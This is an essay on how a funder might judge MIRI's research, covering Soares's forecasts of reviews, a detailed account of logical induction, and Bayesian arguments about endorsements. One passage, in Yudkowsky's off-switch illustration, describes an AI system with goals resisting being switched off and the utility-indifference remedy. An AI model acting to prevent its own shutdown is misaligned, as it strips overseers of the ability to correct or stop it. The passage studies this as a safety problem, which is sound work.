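Soares's written comments on that paper help to explain why his prediction was off. He thought most reviewers wouldn't understand it and a few would dismiss it as impossible because of Gödel's theorems. The actual reviewer knew the subject well, explained why Gödel's theorems did not rule the method out, and found the paper exceptionally well written. Open Philanthropy had looked for someone with the right background, and Soares may have been imagining a more typical computer scientist. If so, the result is mildly encouraging for a funder, because it suggests that a well-chosen outsider can recognise good work of this kind more easily than MIRI supposed, though it is only one review.

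The forecasts also show how little Soares thought a disappointing review should count. Suppose they describe how reviewers would treat valuable work, as MIRI believed this was. He gave the online-learning paper a 92% chance of getting less than a "good". Even if worthless papers never got a "good", failing to get one would have a likelihood ratio of 0.92, and would lower a funder's estimate from 50% to 48%. For all four papers together, treating the reviews as independent, the ratio is

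0.80 × 0.92 × 0.75 × 0.90 ≈ 0.50

so four disappointments would lower the estimate from 50% to 33% at most. A plainly "bad" review could count for more. Soares gave "Inductive Coherence" only a 20% chance of one, so if worthless papers nearly always got a "bad", the ratio would be close to 0.2. It was therefore a real loss that nobody had agreed beforehand where "meh" ended and "bad" began.

### Predictions in words

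Soares also described what reviewers would write, and some of these predictions are easier to check than his percentages. He expected most reviewers of "Inductive Coherence" to find the paper well written and the mathematics correct, but to wonder whether it was hard and what problem it solved. One external reviewer wrote almost exactly this, saying that the theorems seemed correct and the writing was clear, but that they couldn't see why these were the right properties to study. For the online-learning paper, he expected complaints that MIRI had ignored standard simplifications, and both an external reviewer and an adviser made them.

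Soares was wrong about errors. He wrote that he would be "quite surprised" if anyone called the online-learning result incorrect, apart from typos, and he said much the same about serious technical flaws in the papers generally. The paper's first external reviewer wrote that "the validity of the results cannot be established", which is not strictly a claim that the theorem is false. But the second reviewer also doubted that all the arguments were rigorous, and questioned the example MIRI had used to justify its definitions. Of the failed predictions, this one should concern a funder most, because outsiders can check for errors without sharing MIRI's view of what matters. It is better evidence of how the group checks its work than of the worth of its ideas.

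Soares also predicted how the funder's technical advisers would judge the papers. He thought "bad" was their most likely answer on whether such work would help with the risk from AI, giving it a 45% chance for "Inductive Coherence" and 55% for the theorem-prover paper. The published ratings, mostly around "less promising than usual", broadly match his predictions. Both sides already knew they disagreed about relevance, so the ratings probably reflected the advisers' existing opinions more than anything they found in the papers.

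He was more hopeful about progress, giving the theorem-prover paper a 50% chance of "good" and "Inductive Coherence" 45%. He expected most of the advisers to feel unsure why MIRI cared about logical uncertainty, and would have been very surprised if one had claimed to understand exactly why and still dismissed the result. That prediction held up, as the adviser on "Inductive Coherence" thought it very possible that they had misjudged the result, and the adviser on the online-learning paper wasn't sure what obstacle MIRI had in mind. The missing fourth grade would have been useful here, because "meh" can mean either "I understand this and it doesn't matter" or "I don't know what this is", and a funder should treat those quite differently.

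### Yudkowsky's case against judging by difficulty

Yudkowsky answered with an argument about what progress looks like and gave no percentages. He claimed that useful ideas would look simple to a reviewer because of how safety research advances, which he illustrated with the problem of giving an AI system an off switch.

At first people joke that they want AI to have an off switch, but that it might be dangerous to be the one holding it. Next they see an open research problem in the joke. A system with goals has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, since it can't pursue its goals afterwards. Stuart Armstrong proposed a remedy called utility indifference, which adjusts the system's goals so that it expects to do equally well whether or not someone presses the switch. Yudkowsky and Fallenstein found that the original proposal failed completely. Yudkowsky still counted it as a lot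 of progress, because a student who has seen the idea fail knows there is a problem to solve. A solution for an idealised machine with unlimited computing power would come later, and one that works with real machine learning much later still.

On this account, much of the early benefit comes from stating problems clearly enough that more people see they are unsolved, which takes no difficult mathematics. Yudkowsky's email adds a reason to distrust hard proofs, which is that researchers who compete to look impressive are drawn to problems on which they can produce such proofs, whether or not the problems matter.

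The argument is a good reason not to rank papers by difficulty. On that view, the theorem-prover paper wouldn't rank above the online-learning result just for being harder. But most papers that look easy aren't deep, so the funder still needs a way to pick out the ones that are. Yudkowsky could have provided one by predicting which of the submitted results had a simple core that would last, and the funder could have checked his predictions a few years later.

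### Discounting the experts in advance

After the 2016 grant, one critic raised this with Soares in a long online exchange. MIRI's predictions and its replies to the reviewers seemed to imply that even experts could not appreciate the work without talking to MIRI at length. The critic found this hard to believe, because it was difficult to imagine a fairer hearing. The review had involved outside specialists, more than 100 hours of Dewey's time, and two participants, Dewey and Christiano, who had worked with MIRI before. The critic thought a simpler explanation was that MIRI was working on the wrong problems or wasn't doing very good research. If a group can attribute every failure to persuade people to their lack of background, it loses the main check on its work.

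Both explanations predict poor reviews, so the accuracy of Soares's forecasts can't show which is right. They differ on how a reviewer's opinion should change as the reviewer learns more. If the obstacle is a lack of background knowledge, the people who know the most should be the most favourable. Christiano fits that pattern, but Dewey doesn't. Soares admitted that the gap between Dewey's views and MIRI's had surprised him, since Dewey had a background in alignment and he and MIRI had spent a lot of time trying to understand each other.

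Soares blamed himself for it. Partway through the review, Dewey wrote up what he had understood, and Soares found that some ideas he thought he had explained had come across very differently. Soares also said he had tried to name the specific AI failure each line of research would prevent, when he should have explained that MIRI mostly didn't choose its problems that way. His explanation is plausible and unusually candid, but he gave it after the reviews, so a funder should give it less weight than the forecasts.

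The critic also asked why MIRI had sent such unimpressive papers. Since people already doubted the technical quality of its research, the critic thought MIRI should obviously have sent whatever academics would rate most highly. Soares replied that Beckstead had asked for MIRI's most important results, so MIRI had listed those. The first item was the clash between the methods in "Inductive Coherence" and the online-learning paper. MIRI hadn't chosen either paper for its difficulty, and the proof in the online-learning paper had taken less than a week. To show technical skill, he might instead have used the "grain of truth" paper and one by Andrew Critch on cooperation between programs with limited computing power. MIRI had in fact submitted the "grain of truth" paper, but Open Philanthropy decided not to review it because it didn't meet the funder's other criteria. MIRI had few papers to choose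 from in any case, having produced only ten directly related to its research agendas between January 2015 and March 2016.

Open Philanthropy described the five results as among MIRI's best "according to MIRI". A reader would naturally take this to mean the best demonstration of what the group could do, but Soares didn't understand the request that way. His forecasts support this, since he had given the online-learning paper an 8% chance of a "good" external review and the "grain of truth" paper more than 40%.

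His warning led to a second misunderstanding. The funder's staff thought he meant that the external reviews would tell them little but the advisers' reviews would still be informative. Soares had meant that the papers were weak evidence of MIRI's technical output, and that the advisers would have to talk to MIRI to see why the papers mattered. MIRI was then surprised at how much weight the decision gave to the advisers' reviews, and this reaction surprised the staff. Beckstead had asked Soares directly which results should count as informative. In the published part of his reply, Soares gave many forecasts but hardly answered that question.

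The critic also bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next evaluation of MIRI would not be more favourable. Open Philanthropy renewed and increased its support in 2017. The critic conceded the bet and concluded that MIRI was doing better than he had thought. The bet was about the funder's opinion, which is only a proxy for the value of the research, but it gave him a clear occasion to change his mind.

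### Did the reviews overlook the framing of problems?

A mathematician who donated to MIRI despite doubts about its approach also objected to the comparison of its output with that of an unsupervised graduate student as unfair. He thought much of the value lay in giving vague problems a technical form, and that the solutions were sometimes easy after that. He would be delighted if he told a bright student to work on AI safety, left them alone for one to three years and got back something like MIRI's work.

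The reviews give some support for this. The funder's question about difficulty assumed that someone else was already working on the same questions, so it covered the work of solving a stated problem but not the work of finding it. The second external reviewer of the online-learning paper, for example, remarked that constructing such an algorithm was a simple exercise for someone reading the paper. Soares placed the achievement earlier, when Garrabrant noticed a deep failure in the standard ideal model of a learner, identified two abilities that might repair it, and found that the obvious way of formalising one ruled out the other.

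Steinhardt, one of the technical advisers, answered that the reviewers had cared a great deal about building theory. He pointed to two external reviewers who had questioned the framing. One asked why the conditions in "Inductive Coherence" were the right ones, and the other doubted that the online-learning setting was a good abstraction of the problem MIRI had described. The mathematician accepted this and admitted that he had read such comments as complaints about unclear writing.

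The published reviews contain more evidence for Steinhardt's view. The reviewer of the theorem-prover paper credited it with spotting a possible connection to self-updating software. An adviser noticed that MIRI was struggling to reconcile its two notions of good reasoning. The adviser thought this was perhaps more interesting than the paper under review and could imagine it "panning out". So at least one reader saw the result Soares considered most important, but was only mildly interested in it.

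The two men still disagreed about how to interpret a poor explanation. The mathematician gave MIRI the benefit of the doubt, partly because its researchers had once needed repeated attempts over more than a year to explain to him why decision theory mattered for AI safety. He said the funder was more sceptical and thought that if MIRI couldn't explain the work's value clearly, the work might not have much value. Steinhardt doubted that anyone could judge a definition apart from the theory people manage to build on it. The mathematician partly agreed, but thought that the right definition sometimes makes the answer to an important question obvious without any sophisticated theory.

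Soares had predicted that a computer scientist of Scott Aaronson's calibre would be at least a little excited to see "Inductive Coherence" and the online-learning paper together, and would call them exciting but very preliminary. Open Philanthropy published external reviews of each paper separately, but no review of the two together. One more review, by someone given both papers and a page explaining why their methods clashed, would have been a better test of MIRI's claim about its own best result.

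### What to write down before the reviews arrive

A funder who repeats the exercise should ask the researchers to forecast how reviewers will respond to each paper if it is as valuable as the researchers believe, and how they will respond if it isn't. The second forecast is awkward to give, but without it the funder can't tell whether the researchers expect a bad review or don't think reviews are evidence of a paper's value. If the two forecasts are the same, the funder can save the money it would have spent on reviews and ask the researchers what evidence they would accept instead.

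The reviewers should choose the grade themselves, from a scale that everyone has seen in advance. The scale should include an option for not understanding the work, and separate grades for the choice of problem and for the solution. The researchers should list specific findings that would surprise them, as Soares did with errors in the online-learning paper, and say what they would conclude from each. They should also name the result they consider their best, say whether "best" means most important or most difficult, and state what a reviewer has to read alongside it.

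Before opening the reviews, the funder should also record its own forecasts and how much weight it will give to outside specialists and to its own advisers, and then show this to the researchers. In 2016, that would probably have exposed the misunderstanding about the advisers' reviews while there was still time to arrange a conversation or send a different paper.

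## Judging a major result: logical induction

Logical induction was the newest of the five results that MIRI sent to Open Philanthropy in 2016, and MIRI thought it more impressive than its older work. It is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving those probabilities over time. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) came out that September, a few weeks after the grant.

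Ordinary probability theory can't do this job. One of its rules is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then in standard logic every true statement, such as 1 + 1 = 2, implies that it is. Anyone who followed the rule would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without having calculated it.

### A market in mathematical statements

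Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a reasoner who posts a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence in a formal language, such as the language of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of $0.75 represents a probability of 75%. The reasoner revises the prices every day and has to buy and sell shares at those prices.

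A deductive process runs alongside the market and slowly adds proven sentences to a list. On day *n*, for example, the list might hold every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most *n* characters. The aim is to reach sensible prices long before the proofs arrive.

The traders are computer programs. Each day, a trader uses the current and past prices to decide how many shares to buy or sell. It must compute its strategy in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps it takes on day *n* is limited by some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. The amounts it trades must also change without sudden jumps as prices change.

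A "world" is a way of labelling all the sentences true or false. On each day, a trader's cash and shares have a value in every world that the deductive process has not yet ruled out. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all such worlds, have a lower limit but no upper limit. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at $0.50 forever and a trader buys one share a day. Once the sentence is on the list, each new share is a certain gain of 50 cents, so the trader exploits the market. Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B on its own. A trader who buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents spends $5. In every remaining world at least one of A and B is true, so the shares are worth at least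 $10.

Logical induction adapts an old argument about rational belief. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the rules of probability by showing that a bookmaker can use a set of bets, called a Dutch book, to take money from anyone who breaks them. By their standard, a reasoner is safe only if it knows every logical fact, because a bookmaker who knows a fact the reasoner doesn't can win. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that the reasoner be safe from bookmakers who can compute their bets efficiently.

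### How the algorithm finds the prices

It isn't obvious that such prices exist, since they depend on what traders will do, and traders react to the prices. For example, suppose a sentence is true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and buyers profit. Otherwise it is false and sellers profit. If a trader switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, there would be no price at which it stopped trading.

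Trades have to vary smoothly with price, so that a trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must pass through a price at which it does neither. If the trader would buy at any price, the market can charge $1, which leaves the trader nothing to gain. With many sentences at once, a fixed-point theorem guarantees a set of prices at which the trader can't profit.

To extend this from one trader to all of them, the algorithm goes through a list of the efficiently computable traders and merges their orders into those of a single "supertrader", adding more traders each day. It then sets prices that leave the supertrader with essentially nothing to gain. The merging also caps each trader's losses so that they can't cancel another trader's winnings. If any of these traders could win without limit, the supertrader would too, and the prices prevent that.

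### A digit of π priced too high

The most useful example of the method is a long series of sentences of the form "this digit of π is a 7". The digits are so far out that each sentence takes far longer to check than to write down. Suppose one in ten of the sentences is true, no efficient method can pick out which, and the market keeps pricing them at $0.30.

A trader sells one share at a time. Nine times out of ten the sentence is false and the trader keeps the 30 cents. One time in ten it is true, and the trader pays out $1 and loses 70 cents. The average gain is

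0.9 × 0.30 − 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.27 − 0.07 = $0.20

After 1,000 settled sales the trader is about $200 ahead, and the total keeps growing. This can't happen with a logical inductor, so the price has to fall. If it fell to $0.05, a buyer would gain 5 cents a share on average. The only price that gives neither side an advantage is $0.10.

The trader has to limit its possible losses. If it sold a share every day without waiting for results, unsettled shares would pile up. With 1,000 outstanding, it would be down $700 if every sentence were true, and this possible loss would keep growing without limit. So it sells one share and waits until the deductive process settles the sentence before selling the next. To make its trades vary smoothly with price, it might sell a full share at 12 cents or more, nothing at 11 cents or less, and a fraction in between. Other traders with narrower margins push the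 price closer to 10 cents.

The waiting also explains why the theorem gives no timetable. Each digit takes longer to check than the last, so the trader may place its bets further and further apart. Its winnings will eventually exceed any given amount, but the argument gives no useful limit on how long that will take. Garrabrant and colleagues note that they chose the traders in their proof sketches for simplicity, and that more sophisticated ones would find the mistakes sooner.

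### What the prices eventually do

Most of the properties in the paper follow from the same kind of argument. For each way of reasoning badly, some trader would profit if the market's prices reflected it, so prices in a market that no trader can exploit must stop reflecting it.

The price of each sentence converges. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could keep buying low and selling high forever. The final prices are also consistent with one another, so every theorem ends at 1, every refutable sentence at 0, and the prices of the rest obey the laws of probability.

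A more surprising result is that the market's prices can reflect a pattern long before each case can be proved. Imagine a program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. Running the program on a particular input proves the claim for that input, but each run takes much longer than the one before. If the first run takes one day and each later run takes ten times as long as the last, the tenth takes a billion days. Even so, the price on day *n* of the sentence about the *n*th input approaches 1 as *n* grows. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to start trusting the next ones before he could verify them.

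The prices are also well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the sentences priced near 80 cents turn out true, provided the share of true sentences settles down. That share may never settle. Suppose one unpredictable digit decides a single sentence, the next decides 10, the next 100, and so on. Fifty cents is the right price for each sentence, but after a block of a billion true ones the market looks badly calibrated. For such cases, the general result is only that the share of true sentences comes back close to the price again and again. Calibration is also easy to fake, since a reasoner can price some certainties at 80 cents to raise the share of its 80-cent sentences that are true. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore also prove a stronger result, that where the frequencies settle, no efficient method can find a lasting, predictable bias in the prices.

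The last group of properties concerns self-trust. The market comes to price statements about its own current prices accurately, and to trust its future prices more than its current ones. A logical inductor for Peano arithmetic also comes to give a price near 1 to the claim that no contradiction has a proof shorter than a given length, even when that length grows as fast as any computable function. Well-founded confidence in the axioms' consistency is therefore possible even though Gödel's theorem rules out a proof of it, but the price of the unrestricted claim of consistency still converges to a value below 1.

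### No guarantee on any given day

All these results concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses resources inefficiently, it doesn't select which questions to work on, and the known bounds on how fast its prices improve are poor.

"Logical Induction" proves that if someone changes a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days, the result is still a logical inductor. One could set every price to zero on day 23, or on each of the first billion days, and the market would still meet the criterion. So the criterion alone gives no bound on the error at any particular date. A specific algorithm could do better than the criterion requires, but somebody would have to prove it.

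The word "early" also needs qualifying. Traders have to run in polynomial time, but the market can take any finite amount of time to compute each day's prices. It gets ahead of the deductive process when proofs take much longer still. When a proof takes less time than computing the day's prices, looking for the proof is a better way to get the answer.

### What the theorem says about progress

In April 2016, MIRI announced "Inductive Coherence" and the online-learning paper, which each addressed half of the problem of logical uncertainty but used methods that clashed. Soares reports that attempts to combine their advantages led to logical induction, a "much more interesting and general formalism". Because MIRI had already described this conflict publicly, it could not have invented the problem afterwards to suit the solution.

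One criterion now yields both consistency with logical relations and learning from observed frequencies. For example, ten sentences might say that a distant digit of π is 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. Traders who track frequencies push each price towards 10 cents, and traders who look for inconsistencies make the ten prices add up to $1. If somebody then finds a quick proof that the digit is odd, the prices for the five even digits drop to zero, and the other five must rise to 20 cents each if there is no reason to favour any of them.

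This is very close to what an external reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" had wanted. The reviewer had asked for natural examples, and Soares replied with one from arithmetic. Peano arithmetic has infinitely many axioms, and some earlier methods treated them as independent, so the probability that all of them were true came out as zero. A method with that flaw can't reason about arithmetic at all. A logical inductor assigns a probability above zero to any consistent set of axioms that a program can list.

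The other external reviewer had made five objections to "Inductive Coherence", and a funder can check each of them against the new paper:

| Objection to "Inductive Coherence" | Does it apply to logical induction? |
|---|---|
| No clear reason to want these particular properties | Largely answered, because the new criterion implies them and many others |
| The algorithm takes far too long | Still applies |
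| Nobody can tell how close an early estimate is to the final one | Still applies |
| If the axioms can't settle a statement, its final probability may mean nothing | Partly answered, because such probabilities are consistent with one another and never reach 0 or 1 |
| No obvious way to include prior beliefs | Partly answered, because one can add a statement as an assumption and the result is still a logical inductor |

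The online-learning paper assumed that the learner could follow a forecaster who was already the best possible. Logical induction needs no such assumption. It also handles the kind of example used in that paper, where one coin toss decides each block of answers and the blocks keep growing. Soares explained that the simplest standard method becomes nearly certain that heads will come next after a long block of heads. A logical inductor's prices instead stay near 50 cents.

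The strongest evidence of progress is that the algorithm has many desirable properties it wasn't designed to have. Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that people have wanted from reasoning of this kind. They designed the algorithm to have only two of them, that a computer can run it and that traders can't exploit it, and then proved that ten more follow. Building in each property separately would have shown much less. Many of the items come from philosophers and mathematicians who wrote decades earlier, which reduces the risk that the researchers chose the list to favour their own method. They also list three properties the algorithm lacks. It isn't efficient, it can't decide what to think about, and it can't become certain of a general rule just by seeing more and more instances. That last ability is provably incompatible with some of the other properties. It is unclear whether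 the algorithm has the remaining two.

The result also does well by the standard Yudkowsky had proposed, that a lasting idea should have a simple core. The criterion can be stated in one sentence, although the paper is more than 120 pages long, mostly definitions and proofs.

"Logical Induction" also provided evidence about MIRI's recent recruits, whose work Open Philanthropy had particularly wanted to see. MIRI had hired two of the paper's five authors, Garrabrant and Critch, within roughly the previous year.

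As an invented example, suppose a result as good as logical induction appears in 30% of programmes making real progress on logical uncertainty and in 3% of those that aren't. The likelihood ratio is 10, so a funder who initially gave a programme a 20% chance of making real progress should move to about 71%. That is a large change from one paper, but it seems about right for logical induction.

But logical uncertainty was only one of four topics in highly reliable agent design. If a complete theory needs all four and each has an independent 50% chance of being solved, the chance of solving them all is about 6%. Completely solving one would raise that to 12.5%, and logical induction didn't completely solve logical uncertainty. In 2015 Soares had set MIRI the goal of a "fully naturalized AIXI by 2020". AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that no computer can run and that stands outside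 the world it acts on. Naturalising it means making it part of that world. This goal gave the funder a date and a much more demanding standard for judging progress than another good theorem. In its autumn 2016 fundraising appeal, MIRI called logical induction a promising step towards the goal but said it was still unclear how far the method could go.

### The further step to safety

The theorem is almost no help in deciding whether safer AI requires a theory of logical uncertainty. The best available arguments against a connection are the ones the advisers made in Open Philanthropy's published reviews of the two earlier papers. Those papers had weaker results, so each objection needs to be checked against this theorem.

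The adviser on "Inductive Coherence" thought the paper was about how powerful a reasoner is and had little to do with whether it is safe. The adviser warned about false certainty at the moment of action, and also argued that a system that misses some pattern can still be safe if it knows how unsure it should be. Logical induction partly answers this objection, because it provides the calibration that the adviser said a safe but limited system would need. However, the calibration holds only in the long run. The theorem about changing prices on finitely many days means that a logical inductor can be certain of a falsehood on the day it has to act, so the adviser's warning still applies in full.

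Soares replied that MIRI was using simple mathematical models to fill the most basic gaps in the understanding of good reasoning, not aiming for perfection. He described the general method as trying to design a safe system in theory, with a computer the size of Jupiter if necessary, and looking for obstacles that nobody knows how to overcome even then. This is a reasonable way to find problems, but it doesn't show whether they are the ones that will cause accidents in systems with ordinary computers.

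The adviser also thought that long-run guarantees were easy to get. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, estimates its chance of winning from each position. If it recognises that it can win from one position, it should also recognise that it can win from an earlier position that lets it move there. This is a kind of logical consistency. With unlimited search AlphaGo would play perfectly, and the adviser expected that it would be easy to prove stronger results about such a system than those in "Inductive Coherence". The adviser wanted to see work more like double Q-learning. Q-learning, a common way of training systems by reward, tends to overestimate how good situations are. Double Q-learning corrects for this, and it also improved performance in modern systems.

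Logical induction weakens the charge that such results are easy to produce, because no similar result for a game-playing program would cover every sentence of arithmetic, including sentences about the program's own estimates. It doesn't weaken the comparison with double Q-learning, which fixed a known fault in systems people were using. Soares agreed that work like double Q-learning was a good use of effort, but thought the machine-learning community would do it anyway.

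The adviser's third complaint was that "Inductive Coherence" didn't seem like a deep result that would illuminate other things. Of the adviser's objections, this one has held up the worst. The adviser had half expected that, having seen more promise in reconciling MIRI's two notions of good reasoning than in the paper itself. The new logical induction criterion connects gambling arguments, statistics and self-reference. Soares wrote that recent progress on logical uncertainty had already suggested some very early-stage ideas in decision theory.

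An external reviewer of the online-learning paper found it "rather intriguing if not self-defeating" to assume unlimited computing power in this setting, since the question only arises because computing power is limited. The objection applies less strongly to logical induction. Its algorithm can run on a computer in principle, but the reasoner still needs far more computing power than the traders it has to withstand. Soares defended the running time of "Inductive Coherence" by arguing that a computable ideal is already progress, and the same defence applies here.

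The adviser on the online-learning paper was more sympathetic to the subject. This adviser thought that AI systems are probably safer when people understand them better in theory, and called that "already a relatively good reason" to work on the subject. But the adviser preferred to assume that designers will make some mistakes and to make systems robust to them, whereas MIRI seemed to try very hard to get the underlying model right. Logical induction follows MIRI's approach and provides no evidence about which approach is better.

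Soares gave two arguments for relevance. The first is that an advanced system has a reason to correct flaws in its reasoning, because they get in the way of its goals. A safety measure that relies on the system staying irrational in some way may then stop working, so it helps to know what good reasoning looks like. The second, more ambitious argument treats all of AI as a problem of logical uncertainty. In this argument, a function takes an action and returns how good the world would be if the system took it. Choosing well means finding an input with a high output, even though the function is far too complicated to calculate.

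The second argument is too broad for a funder's purposes. If all of AI is a problem of logical uncertainty, then a better theory of it would help anyone who wants a more capable system, whatever the system is for. The first argument is more specific to safety, but it supports studying ideal reasoning in general and gives no particular reason to expect the logical induction criterion to describe it correctly.

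A funder can still judge logical induction by the work that follows it. If it is the first step that MIRI took it to be, later work should produce bounds for finite dates, an approximation that someone can run, or an explanation of a fault in a real system. If years go by and all the follow-up papers are about the long run, the advisers were probably right.

### A confidential talk to two people

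MIRI had not yet written up the result when Open Philanthropy made its decision. While Open Philanthropy was commissioning external reviews, MIRI asked it to keep the result confidential. Beckstead's email to MIRI listed it as "Secret result (only Paul and Daniel)", meaning Paul Christiano and Daniel Dewey. MIRI presented the result to them in person, and both wrote reviews, which Open Philanthropy did not publish.

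A talk of this kind was enough for the two men to check what the criterion was, whether it combined the abilities from the earlier papers, and roughly why a market would have these properties. They could also raise counterexamples and see whether the researchers had answers. Christiano was a good person to ask because he had published on the same problem in 2014. He was also the adviser most likely to be impressed. Soares had given a 70% chance that Christiano would see even the two earlier papers, taken together, as legitimate progress.

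They could hardly have checked the proofs. The misapplied bound in the online-learning paper was a single step between two equations, which nobody would notice in a talk. No specialists in logic or prediction markets had heard the idea, so none could say whether it was new. The published paper acknowledges a close resemblance to earlier work that used prediction markets to design a learning algorithm, a connection a specialist might have pointed out.

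MIRI's strongest result got the lightest examination of the five. Three of the four advisers had not heard the talk, and they could give the result little weight when the group met. Open Philanthropy said it would remain substantially uncertain whether the result was better than MIRI's older work until it could review a written version. It made a one-year grant of $500,000, with a strong chance of renewal, instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years that it had considered. Waiting was sensible given what it could check. A year's delay slowed MIRI's growth somewhat, but it gave the funder time to read the proofs and see how other people reacted.

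The funder had easier ways to learn more. MIRI could have let one outside logician read a draft in confidence, or the funder could have promised a further payment once a specialist had checked a written proof. Publication didn't settle everything immediately. That autumn MIRI said it was submitting the paper to journals, and the critic who had bet against MIRI pointed out that the first people to praise the paper on blogs were already close to the institute. The endorsement that Open Philanthropy cited a year later was separate evidence.

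### When AI systems can write the proofs

In 2016 a long, correct proof was good evidence that its authors were able mathematicians, because no one else could have written it. By 2026 AI systems could prove research-level results, so such a proof had become weaker evidence of its authors' ability.

Suppose that without help from AI systems, 40% of strong groups and 4% of weak ones would produce an impressive theorem over the life of a grant. The theorem then has a likelihood ratio of 10, enough to raise a funder's estimate that the group is strong from 20% to 71%. If AI systems raise the rates to 60% and 40%, the ratio falls to 1.5 and the estimate reaches only about 27%. The theorem may be just as true and useful, so its value as progress on the problem doesn't fall in the same way. It may even be easier to check, if the proof comes in a form that a computer can verify.

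Funders would then have to judge researchers' ability more by what they chose to prove. For logical induction, the researchers had to notice that two reasonable demands conflicted and find one criterion that met both. AI systems may come to help with that too, so a funder would want dated notes or earlier papers that show who had the idea, as MIRI's two papers of April 2016 did.

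## Weighing one outstanding researcher's endorsement

Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI in October 2017 with $3.75 million over three years, after giving $500,000 for one year in 2016. It said it made the decision largely because one machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction, and because it had by then recommended several more grants in AI safety.

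The total grant was 7.5 times the 2016 amount, but the yearly funding rose only 2.5 times, to $1.25 million. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) explains that this was half of what MIRI conservatively estimated it could usefully spend each year from 2018 to 2020. MIRI had to raise the other half elsewhere because Open Philanthropy usually avoids providing more than half of an organisation's funding.

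Open Philanthropy would probably have renewed the grant in some form anyway, and in 2016 it had thought a case could be made for any figure up to $1.5 million a year, so the review only has to explain the increase and the longer commitment. The funder had also planned a more thorough reassessment for 2018, but the 2017 grant committed money well past that date. To renew the grant in 2018, it had expected to need a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case for the theory's relevance, impressive results from MIRI's newer machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit.

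### What the review was supposed to show

Open Philanthropy didn't name the reviewer, but described them as interested in AI safety and rated as outstanding by at least one of its close advisers and by the machine learning community generally. It had previously found nobody who met these criteria to a comparable extent and was comparably excited about MIRI's technical research.

The balance of its technical advisers' opinions and arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of the research's value. But after the review, the case seemed "much more robust" that MIRI's research has a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", taking into account how different it is from other safety research. Open Philanthropy added that it wouldn't generally make such a grant to a lab because of one review. In MIRI's case, the review added to the reasons it had given in 2016, such as MIRI's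 thoughtfulness, shared values and history of work on the problem.

A more robust case need not mean a much higher probability. Earlier in 2017, in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, Dewey had estimated about a 10% chance that this research, if it reached maturity, would significantly help people build aligned AI, which most people would already call nontrivial. But his estimate depended partly on his respect for MIRI's staff, and a good outside review gives it some independent support. Open Philanthropy published no estimate from before or after the review, so outsiders can't tell how much the review changed its estimate.

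The funder's other reason for giving more was that it had since made more grants in the field, so it was less worried that a large one would look like an outsized endorsement of MIRI. This is a sensible reason, but it would have applied equally if the reviewer had disliked the paper. Anyone who judges the review by the size of the increase will therefore overestimate how strong the review was.

### Why one reader might count for a lot

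If most readers lack the background to judge MIRI's work, their indifference is weak evidence against it, and one reader who has that background may see what the others miss.

Dewey had already reasoned this way about MIRI's decision theory. He was fairly sure it was a very significant step forward for philosophy, mostly because he had talked with a very small number of philosophers who had seriously evaluated it. It had far fewer advocates among professional philosophers than he would have expected, which he attributed to social dynamics and poor communication. He didn't make the same allowance for highly reliable agent design as a whole, partly because he had no comparable grounds for thinking it was good work. The 2017 review provided some, though from only one person. Dewey had also written that he didn't know how many strong advocates among AI researchers would change his mind, because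 it would depend on who they were and "what story they told" about their interest. The public can learn something about who the reviewer was from Open Philanthropy's three criteria, but not how the reviewer explained their interest in the work.

A funder that backs long shots has a further reason to listen to one enthusiast. Suppose one programme has a 5% chance of producing a benefit worth 100, and a safer one has a 50% chance of producing a benefit worth 6. The long shot is worth 5 on average and the safer programme 3, so the long shot is the better grant even though most reviewers would rightly predict that it will fail. The funder needs to know whether the 5% is realistic, and one well-argued review may be enough to persuade it.

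This argument can also justify plenty of weak research programmes, because they too have an able admirer. If the long shot's chance of success is really 1%, its expected value is only 1 and the safer programme is better. The word "nontrivial" could describe a 1% chance as well as the higher one.

### How selection weakens an endorsement

The value of a favourable review also depends on how the funder obtained it. To illustrate with invented figures, a qualified reader might be very positive about 20% of valuable work and 5% of worthless work. If the funder chooses one reader in advance and that reader is very positive, the likelihood ratio is 4, which raises a 10% estimate that the work is valuable to about 31%.

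Now the funder asks 20 readers, who judge independently, and reports only that at least one was very positive. The chance of this is

1 − 0.80²⁰ ≈ 0.99 if the work is valuable

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64 if it is worthless

At least one of 20 readers would admire nearly two-thirds of worthless programmes. The likelihood ratio for a single endorsement is therefore about 1.5, which raises the estimated chance that a programme is worthwhile to only about 15%.

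If the funder also reveals that the other 19 readers were not very positive, the result counts against the work. With the same figures, the ratios for different numbers of readers are:

| Readers asked | At least one very positive | Exactly one very positive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 0.15 |

The table treats all readers as equally good judges. If the enthusiast understands the subject much better than the other readers, the others' lack of enthusiasm should count for less. Open Philanthropy's criteria are a reasonable attempt to identify such a reader, but they protect against selection bias only if the funder set them before it saw the review, because almost any enthusiast has some combination of qualities that earlier readers lacked. Open Philanthropy didn't say when it chose the criteria.

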